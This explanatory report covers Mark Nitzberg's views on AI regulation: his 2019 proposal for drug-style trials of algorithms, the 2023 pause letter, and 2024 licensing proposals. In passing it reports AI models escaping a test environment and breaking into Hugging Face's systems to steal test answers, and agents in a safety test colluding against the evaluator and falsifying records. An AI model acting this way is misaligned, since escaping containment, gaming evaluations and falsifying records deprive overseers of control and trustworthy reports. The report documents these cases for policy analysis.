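# Mark Nitzberg, the 2023 AI pause letter and his views on AI regulation

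## Who Mark Nitzberg is, and his 2019 proposal for trials of algorithms

Mark Nitzberg is a computer scientist and the executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. His public record on AI regulation consists mainly of a 2019 magazine article proposing drug-style trials for algorithms, his signature on the March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (the pause letter), a 2024 article on licensing, and several international statements from 2025 and 2026. He wrote or signed nearly all of these with other people, so it is often hard to tell which views are his own.

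### Training and posts

Nitzberg began studying AI at MIT in the early 1980s as what the Wilson Center's *Mark Nitzberg* calls a "stowaway student". He completed a doctorate on computer vision and human perception at Harvard in 1991, under the mathematician David Mumford. He then worked largely in industry. A UC Davis event notice lists Viaweb, an early e-commerce company, and Blindsight, which made technology for people with low vision and where he was founding chief executive. After Amazon's subsidiary A9 bought Blindsight, he became A9's director of computer vision products. SCAI's *Mark Nitzberg* (2025) also lists Bell Laboratories and Microsoft.

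Nitzberg is CHAI's founding executive director. Its scientific head is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) places the centre within the Berkeley AI Research Lab. CHAI starts from the worry that machines more capable than people will meet their objectives in ways that nobody can predict and may do irreversible harm. It aims to turn the field toward "provably beneficial" systems. Its sponsors include the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that later organised the pause letter.

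Nitzberg has also served as interim executive director of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). His FAR.AI profile, *Mark Nitzberg*, lists this post alongside the one at CHAI. Russell chaired the steering committee that began work on the association in May 2024, according to CDAC Network, an IASEAI affiliate. The association became a non-profit that November and held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Its mission is to ensure that AI systems "operate safely and ethically", according to the Future of Life Institute's grant page, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), which recommends $1.95 million for the association's general support.

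### A feed that changes its users

In August 2019 the magazine WIRED published "AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. Accounts of the byline differ. CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019) names Nitzberg and Olaf Groth, his co-author on the book *Solomon's Code*. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency?* lists Groth, Nitzberg and Russell. The longer list is probably complete, since it is in the form of a citation, while CHAI's notice is a short news item about its own director. Either way, the article was written jointly, so nothing in it can be attributed to Nitzberg alone.

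According to CHAI's summary, Nitzberg and his co-authors blamed a rise in political radicalism on news feeds that use adaptive reinforcement learning to pick stories and on bots that amplify targeted messages. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score for each, and adjusts itself to score higher. In a feed, the action is choosing the next story, and the score is usually some measure of engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. A system that maximises clicks over many months can find what a user already likes, or it can change the user into someone who clicks more on what it offers. If changing the user raises the score, training will tend to favour it, even if nobody at the company intends it.

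The following year, Nitzberg and the political scientist John Zysman gave the example of YouTube in *Governing AI* (Zysman and Nitzberg, 2020). YouTube's software had the narrow objective of keeping people interested in each successive video. *Governing AI* relies on the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's observation that the recommendations held viewers by offering ever more extreme versions of what they had just seen. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, and videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial.

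This evidence was not enough to support the claim that feeds had caused radicalism. Tufekci observed what the software recommended, but we don't know from this how many viewers changed their minds as a result. Tech Policy Press' *Experiments Are the Best Kind of Transparency* describes the causal evidence on a related question, the mental health of young people, as often less definitive than experiments run on the platforms themselves could provide. This uncertainty weakens the 2019 article's diagnosis but supports its proposal for trials. If nobody can say how feeds affect people, there is a good case for testing a new one before releasing it to a billion users.

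Ordinary software testing would not reveal this harm, because it occurs in users rather than in the code. Engineers write unit tests, which check that one component gives the right output for a given input, and integration tests, which check that the components work together. Both compare a program with its specification. A feed that slowly moves its users toward conspiracy videos can pass all of these tests, because its specification requires relevant videos, delivered quickly, and doesn't cover what viewers will believe in six months.

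### The agency and its trials

Nitzberg and his co-authors proposed a public body to organise what CHAI's notice calls "digital-clinical trials", which would study an algorithm's effects on society before its wide release. In the passage that AI Now reprints, the body would have the authority of a government agency like the FDA and technical knowledge as deep as that of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. It would include psychologists and sociologists as well as programmers and economists. The mix is needed because programmers can measure clicks but would need help to measure a harm such as a change in a person's politics.

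Most code would never go before the agency. Nitzberg and his co-authors wanted "distinct trigger points on when to review and at what level of scrutiny", and they noted that the FDA has more power over pharmaceuticals than over nutritional supplements. In the United States a new drug needs approval before sale and a supplement does not, so if algorithms were treated the same way, many would reach the public without a trial.

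The following example of the procedure, including its numbers, is invented. Its stages copy those of drug testing, which goes from the laboratory to a small group and then to the market.

Suppose a video service with 100 million users has a new recommendation algorithm that learns from viewing time. Its reach and its method of learning trigger a review. The company first runs the algorithm on simulated users whose tastes shift slightly with each video, and the agency's staff look for drift toward extreme material. Next, 20,000 volunteers take part in a six-month trial. Half of them, chosen at random, get the new feed while the rest keep the old one, and everyone answers the same questions about politics before and after. The two groups start level, but at the end 6% of the new-feed group hold extreme views, compared with 5% of the old-feed group. With groups of 10,000, the standard error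 of that difference (the typical size of a gap due to chance alone) is about 0.32 percentage points. The one-point gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Across the whole service, it would mean a million more people with extreme views. The agency would refuse release or tell the company to change the score that the algorithm maximises. If the groups had ended level, the company could release the new feed and the agency would keep monitoring it.

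By the same arithmetic, a shift of a tenth of a point would still affect 100,000 people, but the trial would need more than 900,000 volunteers in each group to detect it with equal confidence.

### Whether such trials could work

Simulation looks like the weakest stage, because a simulated user's tastes change by whatever rule the modeller wrote, while the trial is supposed to reveal how real tastes change. A simulation can catch a crude fault, but it cannot show that a feed is safe.

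Using real volunteers solves that problem, but some of the harm is collective. Once everybody has the new feed, publishers start writing for it, bot operators learn how to exploit it, and friends pass on what it showed them. Little of this happens while only 10,000 people have it. A trial could assign whole towns to one feed or the other, which would capture how friends affect each other but not much of the change in publishers. A trial before release can therefore screen out feeds that harm users individually, but it cannot measure the effect on a whole society, which was the authors' larger concern.

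An adaptive feed also keeps learning after it is approved, whereas an approved drug remains the same molecule. Within weeks, the feed may no longer be the system that passed the trial, so monitoring after release would have to matter more than the phrase "drug trial" suggests.

Even so, other people proposed randomised trials independently. *How to Assess Platform Impact on Mental Health and Civic Norms*, published in Tech Policy Press, separates acute harms, which moderators can find by reading individual posts, from structural harms, which affect whole groups of users over time. For structural harms, it recommends public health methods, with randomised trials as the gold standard. The philosopher Carissa Véliz made a similar case in Harvard Business Review's *We Should Test AI the Way the FDA Tests Medicines* (2021), though she was worried about predictive algorithms that mistake correlation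 for causation and so produce self-fulfilling prophecies.

Somebody would also have to set the trigger points, and the passage that AI Now reprints doesn't specify who. A threshold based on the number of users would give companies a reason to stay just under it, while one based on the learning method would cover almost every modern feed. Zysman and Nitzberg observed in 2020 that different interests are represented in different forums, and that the choice of forum therefore strongly influences the rules. Large platforms would presumably be well represented in any forum that set these trigger points.

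Choosing what to measure may be harder still. A cancer trial can count deaths, but a feed trial would have to measure something like radicalism, and people disagree about which opinions are radical. *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (2025), from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, warns that too much regulation of algorithmic curation "invites government control over the free flow of information" and raises serious First Amendment concerns. An agency that blocked a feed because its users had moved to the right, or to the left, would face that objection. It could instead measure how far opinions move in any direction, which suits the proposal's stated aim of protecting "the cognitive autonomy of individuals". But a feed that teaches people something also moves their opinions, so the agency would need a way to tell teaching from manipulation.

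### AI Now's assessment

Others had made the comparison with the FDA before 2019. The AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the large technology companies, dates such proposals to 2017 and quotes Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" alongside the WIRED article. In its own study, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the institute asks what regulators could usefully borrow from the agency.

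The main attraction of trials is that companies would have to check their systems for harm before release. The usual American practice is to act afterwards. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* describes how investigations often begin with bad press, a whistleblower, or an audit by outside researchers, which leaves the most burdensome work to people with few resources. Trials would also produce information. AI Now credits the FDA with organising a whole field of expertise about medicines, in passages that Remmelt (2024) excerpted from the study in *Lessons from the FDA for AI*. For social media this may be the better argument, because outsiders can establish little about the effects of feeds, and even a trial that blocked nothing would produce data that nobody outside the companies now has.

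The AI Now Institute worries that such an agency could slide into "check-box certification", draw attention away from existing enforcement powers, and give industry an opening to capture its regulator. Its *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* adds that a new agency would overlap with existing ones and have to work alongside them, since AI has uses across the economy. AI Now does not settle whether an independent agency is the right path.

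Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue against this kind of regulation in R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. They count 15 cabinet agencies, 50 independent commissions and more than 430 departments in the federal government, and doubt that it needs another regulator. They also expect that requiring approval before release would lead to technological stagnation. Their concern about delay is fair, since approval would hold up good feeds as well as bad ones. Their count of agencies is less persuasive, because it doesn't show that any of them can test a feed.

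Nitzberg and his co-authors were concerned with social media in 2019, whereas much of this later argument was about other systems. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. The 2019 article is evidence that Nitzberg favoured pre-release testing of systems that influence very large numbers of people, but not that he then wanted limits on frontier models.

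### From algorithms to platforms

Nitzberg's other statements before 2023 mostly cover the same subjects. On 30 January 2020 he spoke at UC Davis with Hemant Bhargava, a professor of technology management, and took questions from students. Davis Media Access' recording is titled *Artificial Intelligence or Sophisticated Mimicry*, which is close to a theme of the paper he published with Zysman that December. In it, they described machine learning as statistical inference that still lacked "the context-sensitivity of a typical toddler or house-pet". They advised policymakers to focus on narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) and leave artificial general intelligence aside for now, though they noted that the larger risks were part of Nitzberg's professional responsibilities.

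Zysman and Nitzberg write in that paper that "reviewing each algorithm is not an effective approach to governance," which is hard to square with the WIRED article. The two positions are partly compatible, because Zysman and Nitzberg were objecting to the inspection of code, which requires scarce experts, raises intellectual property problems, and may be impossible even in principle with deep learning. A trial avoids these problems by measuring what happens to users, and trigger points would exempt most algorithms from review. But another aim of the WIRED article was to make the function of algorithms transparent, and in 2020 Zysman and Nitzberg called transparency "at best difficult". Because the paper was written jointly, we can't tell whether Nitzberg had changed his mind or was giving way to his co-author.

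Nitzberg states his own views more clearly in a December 2021 interview, published in English as Venkina (2022), *We need to be careful what we optimize our AI systems for*. He told her that feeds optimise for the company, and "you are a secondary consideration." He wanted standards and oversight bodies for algorithms, like those in other branches of engineering. This supports the general idea of his 2019 proposal, but he didn't repeat the drug-trial scheme. When asked about black-box systems, he also brought up research into systems powerful enough to cause great damage, and said "we're not going to stop the research, but we will want to institute standards". He made an exception for fully autonomous lethal weapons, on which he wanted a hard line. He signed the pause letter fifteen months after the interview.

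In *Algorithms, data, and platforms*, Nitzberg and Zysman (2022) turn from the algorithm to the company that owns it. The large platform firms hold the data and deploy the software, and they set the working rules for both unless the law intervenes. This exposes a gap in the 2019 scheme, because a trial can stop one harmful feed but leaves the firm with its data and its reasons for building the next. According to the journal's summary, Nitzberg and Zysman (2023) combine rules for particular sectors, where the consequences of error differ, with principles that apply to all of them. Between countries, they hope only for interoperability, meaning that different national systems could work together without a single set of rules.

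The 2022 article is still about narrow AI, but its notes do not dismiss general AI, and they list CHAI among the places working to understand it. The notes also mention GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, as an example of a new way to train on text without human labels.

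## The March 2023 pause letter and what his signature shows

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a successor to the GPT-3 model mentioned in Nitzberg and Zysman's notes. In an open letter dated eight days later, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI lab to pause training of anything more powerful. Nitzberg signed it. The letter is the best-known document with his name on it, but it is poor evidence of his views because he didn't write it and seems never to have explained publicly why he signed.

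### What the institute asked for

The pause applied to training, when a model acquires its abilities and before anyone outside the lab can use it. It would therefore have taken effect earlier than the trials in the 2019 article, which applied to finished algorithms. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked the labs to stop for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, with all the key actors taking part. If they could not arrange this quickly, it called for governments to impose a moratorium.

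Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard is stricter than the one for drugs, which regulators will approve despite known harms if the benefits are large enough.

The institute also wanted developers to work with policymakers on governance, and named seven measures as a minimum:

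- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and provenance systems, to help people tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- liability for harm caused by AI
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI will cause, especially to democracy

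The letter does not call for a ban on AI research. The institute wrote that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) adds that products already on the market could stay there, so the pause would not have removed GPT-4. The letter does not mention licensing, which Nitzberg took up in 2024, though its proposals for new regulators and certification come close. It also sets no clear rule for ending the pause. Six months was the minimum, and the closest thing to a condition is the principle that labs should develop powerful systems only once "we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

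### The name on the list

*List of Signatories in the Letter*, a blog's numbered copy of the names from March 2023, has Nitzberg in 32nd place, as "Executive Directer" of CHAI. On its own, this copy is weak evidence that he signed, because the letter leaked onto social media before the institute was ready and people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. On 31 March the institute acknowledged the problem and said that it had improved its process and that the names at the top of the list were genuine.

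The Future of Life Institute's PDF of 5 May 2023 is better evidence. The letter had 27,565 signatures by then, and the PDF lists a sample of the most prominent. Nitzberg is 27th in that sample, with his name still misspelt, so his entry was not removed in the clean-up. The institute says it checks published signatures by verifying emails, filtering out spam and duplicates, and having a member of its vetting team review them. It also sponsors CHAI, and Russell advised on the letter. Both the institute and Russell would have had to miss a forged entry for CHAI's executive director for more than a month, so there is little reason to doubt that Nitzberg signed.

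### How much a signature proves

Staff at the institute wrote the letter. They consulted AI experts, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, and the heads of several non-profits concerned with AI. According to the institute, the other signatories did not help draft the letter and learned of it only when asked to sign. Nitzberg is not among the advisers it names. He could accept the text or refuse it, so his signature does not show which sentences he cared about.

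For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, requesting half-hour interviews and offering online forms to people who had no time for one. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails, a response rate of about a quarter, and spoke with 21 signatories in person. They acknowledge that their sample was small and biased.

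Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

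They did agree that AI development was moving too fast, and they wanted somebody to notice. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter made it easier for companies to justify being cautious. The roboticist Alan Winfield had regulators in mind, and others hoped to reach the public. They often worried about immediate harms, such as convincing falsehoods, better phishing emails and people growing attached to chatbots. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Struckman and Kupiec that civil engineers don't build a new kind of bridge and let the public try it. Nitzberg's 2019 article rests on similar reasoning.

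If the study's 37 respondents are at all typical, a signature is weak evidence that the signer expected a pause, and not much better evidence that he wanted one on exactly the letter's terms. The study is less helpful on what Nitzberg feared. Since he runs CHAI, he is more likely than most of the respondents to have shared the letter's most serious concern, that people could lose control of AI.

In a World Economic Forum article, Russell argued that a pause would let regulation catch up, because the technology was moving fast and governments slowly. Nitzberg runs the same centre as Russell, but he does not appear to have said that he agreed.

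His earlier statements don't settle it either. In his December 2021 interview, he expected research to continue and wanted standards for it. The letter partly fits this, because most research would have continued and the safety protocols were a kind of standard. But a halt to the largest training runs went beyond anything he had asked for before. GPT-4 may have changed his mind about stopping, or he may have signed because he wanted the standards and accepted the pause.

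### Objections and replies

The institute answered its critics within days, noting that its replies did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. The replies, like the letter, are therefore not Nitzberg's own statements.

Many people asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute suggested measuring power by the total computation used in a training run. A lab or regulator can work out this figure before training starts, whereas a model's abilities become clear only once it exists. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or about 3 × 10²³. But OpenAI had not published the same figures for GPT-4, so outsiders could not tell how much computation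 the limit would allow. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed limit would allow stronger models every year.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained at an MIT event that April that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, had already gone further, saying that there were "no literal proposals" in the moratorium, as Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported. Levie exaggerated, given the seven measures, and the institute published separate policy recommendations on 12 April. Altman's criticism is fairer, because engineers could not tell from the letter which training run to cancel, nor auditors which test to apply.

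Another worry was that rivals, especially in other countries, would catch up while the leading labs paused. The institute replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by launching a system that might be uncontrollable. The first half of this reply is weak because the institute admitted on the same page that its governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A six-month pause would have ended before the rules were ready, and the reply about catching up would not apply to a longer one. A better answer is the letter's own requirement that the pause be verifiable and include all key actors, since rivals who also paused could not catch up. The institute did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

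Some doubted that a pause was possible. Axios reported that Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, responded to talk of pulling the plug by saying she was not sure there was "a single plug". The institute pointed to the 1970s, when scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules. That precedent shows that researchers can stop voluntarily, but the biologists were not competing to sell a product to hundreds of millions of people, and the institute itself attributed the AI labs' behaviour to competitive pressure.

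Other critics thought the letter itself was hype. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna called it "criti-hype heavy" on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2023). Criti-hype is criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and so helps advertise its product. Bender and Hanna urged listeners to check the letter's citations, the first of which is a paper on the dangers of language models that Bender co-wrote. Critics also argued that talk of losing control of civilisation distracts from the harm AI already does. The institute answered that it cared about both, and listed discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and the concentration of economic power among present harms.

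This objection applies to the pause but not to the rest of the letter. Stopping the next model would do nothing about a biased system already in use, while liability, auditing and watermarking would help with both kinds of harm. The charge of neglecting present harms also fits Nitzberg poorly, since most of what he had published on regulation until then was about social media feeds and platforms.

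Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for two decades, wrote in TIME that he had not signed because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, treated that proposal as proof that "dystopian AI thinking" was what most needed a pause.

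Yudkowsky's remarks about airstrikes drew the attention, but the underlying disagreement is about whether anyone knows how to make such systems safe. In 2023, nobody had a protocol that could make a model more powerful than GPT-4 safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The institute's plan made sense if six months of work could produce one. Otherwise, the labs would have had to stay paused, which is roughly what Yudkowsky wanted, or resume under a lower standard. The letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months, which allowed for a longer one, but the institute never said what should happen if the protocols weren't ready.

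### No lab paused

The AI companies hardly reacted at first, Meyer (2023) noted in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, a Fortune article published the day after the letter made the news. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told an interviewer that week that he would not commit to a pause. No lab stopped because of the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

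In September, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, which he described as locked in a "race to the bottom". This agrees with what Struckman and Kupiec heard from the signatories. If even the organiser did not expect a pause, there is no reason to suppose that Nitzberg did.

When the six months ended, the institute issued a press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), which shifted the emphasis from stopping to regulating. It recommended requiring holders of large amounts of computing power to register it, auditing powerful systems for risk and bias, and requiring a licence to deploy such systems, granted only on proof that they were safe, secure and ethical. Like the letter, this put the burden of proof on the developer, but at deployment instead of training.

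The release also credits the letter with starting a global conversation, and lists the congressional hearings, White House meetings and stronger draft of the EU's AI law that followed. ChatGPT had reached the public only four months before the letter, so some of this would surely have happened anyway. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who signed the letter, was more critical, and wrote in the same release that no new laws had passed. Nitzberg was not one of the eight prominent signatories, including Marcus, Russell and Bengio, who contributed statements.

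### Slowing down in 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Shortly before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the incident caused widespread alarm inside and outside the labs.

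The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, in case the world needs them later. They did not ask anyone to slow down. Their main concern was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control the results. In 2023 the institute had demanded a verifiable pause as if the means to verify one already existed. The employees wrote that those means do not exist yet, which makes their request much smaller but easier to act on.

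Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and neither had done anything similar in 2023. The signers included famous names but only a small share of the labs' staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes one count, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who signed the 2023 letter, as Nitzberg did, thought the text was "softpedaling" the danger. Because the signers were lab employees, the statement is not evidence about Nitzberg's views either way.

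The employees also appealed directly to the government, whereas in 2023 the institute appealed to the labs first and wanted governments to step in only if the labs failed to arrange a pause. Experts whom Nolan cites attribute this difference to competition. They say no single company can credibly slow down on its own, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The labs therefore want neutral, government-backed guidance that makes a slowdown verifiable and applies the same rules to every company at the same time.

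## The 2024 case for licensing AI systems that cannot be inspected

Fourteen months after the pause letter, Nitzberg returned to regulation as a co-author of *When Code Isn't Law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2024), published online in the journal Policy and Society on 29 May 2024 and in print the following year. The three propose that governments keep the kind of expert agency that oversees aircraft and nuclear reactors, but adapt it to AI systems that nobody can inspect. Their names are in alphabetical order, so the byline doesn't show who wrote what. But because an author can change a text, the article is much stronger evidence that Nitzberg supports licensing than his signature on the letter is that he wanted a pause.

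### Why inspection fails

The title presumably plays on "code is law", legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase for the idea that software restricts people much as statutes do. That idea holds when a programmer has written the restriction. Judge and colleagues point out that in systems built with deep learning, behaviour emerges from training and nobody designs it. Regulators therefore cannot directly analyse such a system, specify what it should do, or audit it against their rules.

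To illustrate those three steps, suppose a manufacturer wants approval for the computer that raises an aircraft's landing gear. It first specifies that the gear must never retract while the wheels carry the plane's weight. Its engineers then find every instruction in the code that can start a retraction and show that each one checks the weight sensor first. Finally, the agency's inspectors audit the paperwork that links the requirement to the code and the tests. If the gear collapses on a runway anyway, investigators can look for the faulty line of code. Hadfield (2026) similarly argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that people can trace an autopilot's failures because people wrote its software, even though it is very complex.

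If the product is a language model and the requirement is that it never help anyone build a biological weapon, even the specification is hard to write, because an explanation of how a virus spreads could help a nurse or a terrorist. The analysis fails because there is no instruction to find; whatever makes the model refuse is spread across billions of numbers set during training. Hadfield, a law and economics scholar at Johns Hopkins University, describes a model that researchers trained further on examples of insecure code. It learned to write insecure code, but also began advising users unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman. In an audit, inspectors could confirm that the company ran its tests, but not that the tests covered what the model will do next month.

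Opacity is only part of the problem. Drug regulators approve medicines whose workings nobody fully understands, a precedent Nitzberg relied on in his 2019 proposal for trials of algorithms. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that this works for drugs because the regulator knows most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can count how often it happens. A general-purpose model can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed.

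Opaque systems are easier to manage when their tasks are narrow. In a 2026 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) report, Paul, Prince and colleagues describe a way to assure the safety of machine learning in aerospace systems through "overarching properties". The developer must show that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system carries it out, and that nothing else in the system does unacceptable harm. Engineers could attempt this for a network that recognises runways, but they could not complete the first step for a chatbot, because nobody can write down everything it is supposed to do. Even in aviation the work is unfinished, because the existing methods were designed for conventional software, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. The 2024 article's claim therefore seems right about language models but too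 sweeping about deep learning as a whole.

The precedents also differ from those used in 2019. A drug agency accepts statistics from a trial, but aviation and nuclear regulators set a higher standard by expecting engineers to explain why a design is safe.

### Containment now, proof later

Even if the agency's usual methods fail on trained models, the paper argues that an approach to oversight that succeeded in aviation and nuclear power "should not be wholly discarded". It recommends that policymakers contain the risks from today's opaque models while supporting research into AI designs that people can prove safe. The agency would limit opaque models until developers can offer systems it can inspect.

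Russell had already proposed much the same sequence to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. In *AI Regulation*, he said that provably safe AI would come eventually and governments could then make it mandatory, but that until then they needed "real regulation". Nitzberg agreed with the plan, but it may not have been his idea, since Russell had proposed it at least ten months before it appeared under three authors' names.

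The weak point is the research. If nobody finds a provably safe design that can compete with opaque ones, containment stops being temporary.

### What a regulator would see and decide

Judge and colleagues write that effective governance "will likely require" five instruments: consolidated authority, licensing, mandatory disclosure of training data and modelling, formal verification, and rapid intervention. The descriptions below of how each might work come from other people's proposals and invented examples, so their details are not evidence of Nitzberg's views.

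Under consolidated authority, one body would hold the main powers over AI and decide which models the rules cover, so a developer would not have to deal with a dozen agencies that disagree. The case against it is that existing agencies know their own industries. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, found that the FAA's present powers generally allow it to govern AI in commercial aviation. But a model that writes software, drafts contracts and answers medical questions belongs to no single industry. Hadfield compares it to electricity, which governments regulate both directly and through the products that run on it. The FAA could keep control of AI in cockpits while a central body regulated the underlying models.

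For disclosure, Hadfield's proposal is the most detailed. She developed it in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, and it would apply to models just beyond GPT-4. Before deployment, a developer would tell a national registry:

- how much computation and data it used, and how many parameters the model has
- what the training data is and where it came from
- which tests it ran for behaviour and safety
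- what it knows about the model's abilities and risks

The information would stay confidential to the government. Officials still couldn't use it to predict the model's behaviour, but they could compare developers. If one company reported a dangerous ability, officials could ask whether its rivals had looked for it.

Rapid intervention is the power to stop a model that is already in use. In his Senate statement, Russell called for a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and removal from the market for systems that break the rules. Hadfield would make commercial buyers responsible for checking that a model's registration is valid, perhaps every time their software calls it. Suspending the registration would then halt most lawful business use within hours, but it would not stop a criminal who had already downloaded the model.

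A kill switch also depends on prompt reporting, because it is of little use to a regulator that learns of an emergency afterwards. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious containment failures, including the Hugging Face break-in, within a few weeks of one another.

### Licensing and its critics

Licensing is the regulator's strongest power because developers need permission to train or release certain models. It has also attracted the most criticism.

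Carpenter wrote a history of the FDA, and he and Ezell take the comparison with drugs more seriously than most people who make it. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. Companies test carefully because the regulator can refuse them, and the test results give the regulator a sound basis for refusing. A company that expects to apply again also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

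The first difficulty with licensing is deciding what the licence covers. A model's risks may change after approval if customers train it further or connect it to new tools. Requiring a new licence for every such change would give the agency more applications than it could handle, but requiring none would let a developer license a low-risk version and leave customers to make it dangerous.

Deciding when to require approval is even harder, because someone can steal and use a model that fails its tests, whereas a drug that fails its trials goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come before a large training run. There would be no model to test at that point. The agency could check the developer's security, its record and the planned amount of computation, but it would be licensing the company more than the product.

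In red teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, but they can only try what they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell recall that the stress tests banks underwent before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave well because it is being tested. *Certified Uncertain*, Depp's September 2026 essay for the Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, describes an OpenAI safety test in which tens of thousands of AI agents had instructions to work alone. Some found one another, organised against the evaluator and learned to falsify parts of the record. Depp concludes that no finite test can certify a system that keeps changing, and he wants continuous checks in place of a licence. His premise is sound, but it doesn't follow that continuous checks can replace a licence. Somebody still needs the power to act on a bad result,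 just as regulators who inspect airlines continuously can also ground them.

Even a well-designed scheme needs staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Despite its experience, the FDA struggles to get studies finished once a drug is on sale. Companies had promised 85 such studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later. An AI agency that licensed first and relied on follow-up studies could expect similar trouble.

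Carpenter and Ezell still do not conclude that licensing is impossible. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and the computing power needed is hard to hide. Their argument applies mainly to copying the FDA, which Judge, Nitzberg and Russell do not propose. But the measurement problem also affects their proposal, because an official who cannot measure risk has no good basis for granting or refusing a licence. The precedents Judge, Nitzberg and Russell cite point to one solution, which is to refuse a licence unless the developer can show that the system is safe, though this could mean refusing all of today's models.

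Thierer and Chilson's warning about stagnation is strongest here. They prefer alternatives that include liability and self-regulation, but Carpenter and Ezell reply that many industries have these alongside approval. Liability alone is a poor safeguard against a disaster whose damages exceed everything the company owns. But approval favours large companies. If the required tests cost $20 million (an invented figure), they would add 2% to the cost of a billion-dollar model and 40% to the cost of a $50 million one. This is a good reason to license only the most capable models, whose developers are best able to pay, but a weaker reason to license none.

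Hadfield would start with only a registry, which would set no standards and require no particular tests, because she thinks governments do not yet know enough to write them. The difference from Judge and colleagues' licensing proposal is smaller than it sounds, because a registration that the government can suspend when it finds a danger is close to a licence, except that it is easy to get. Registration could begin at once and supply the evidence that a licensing agency would need. However, the first dangerous model might be lawfully on the market before anyone had written a rule against it.

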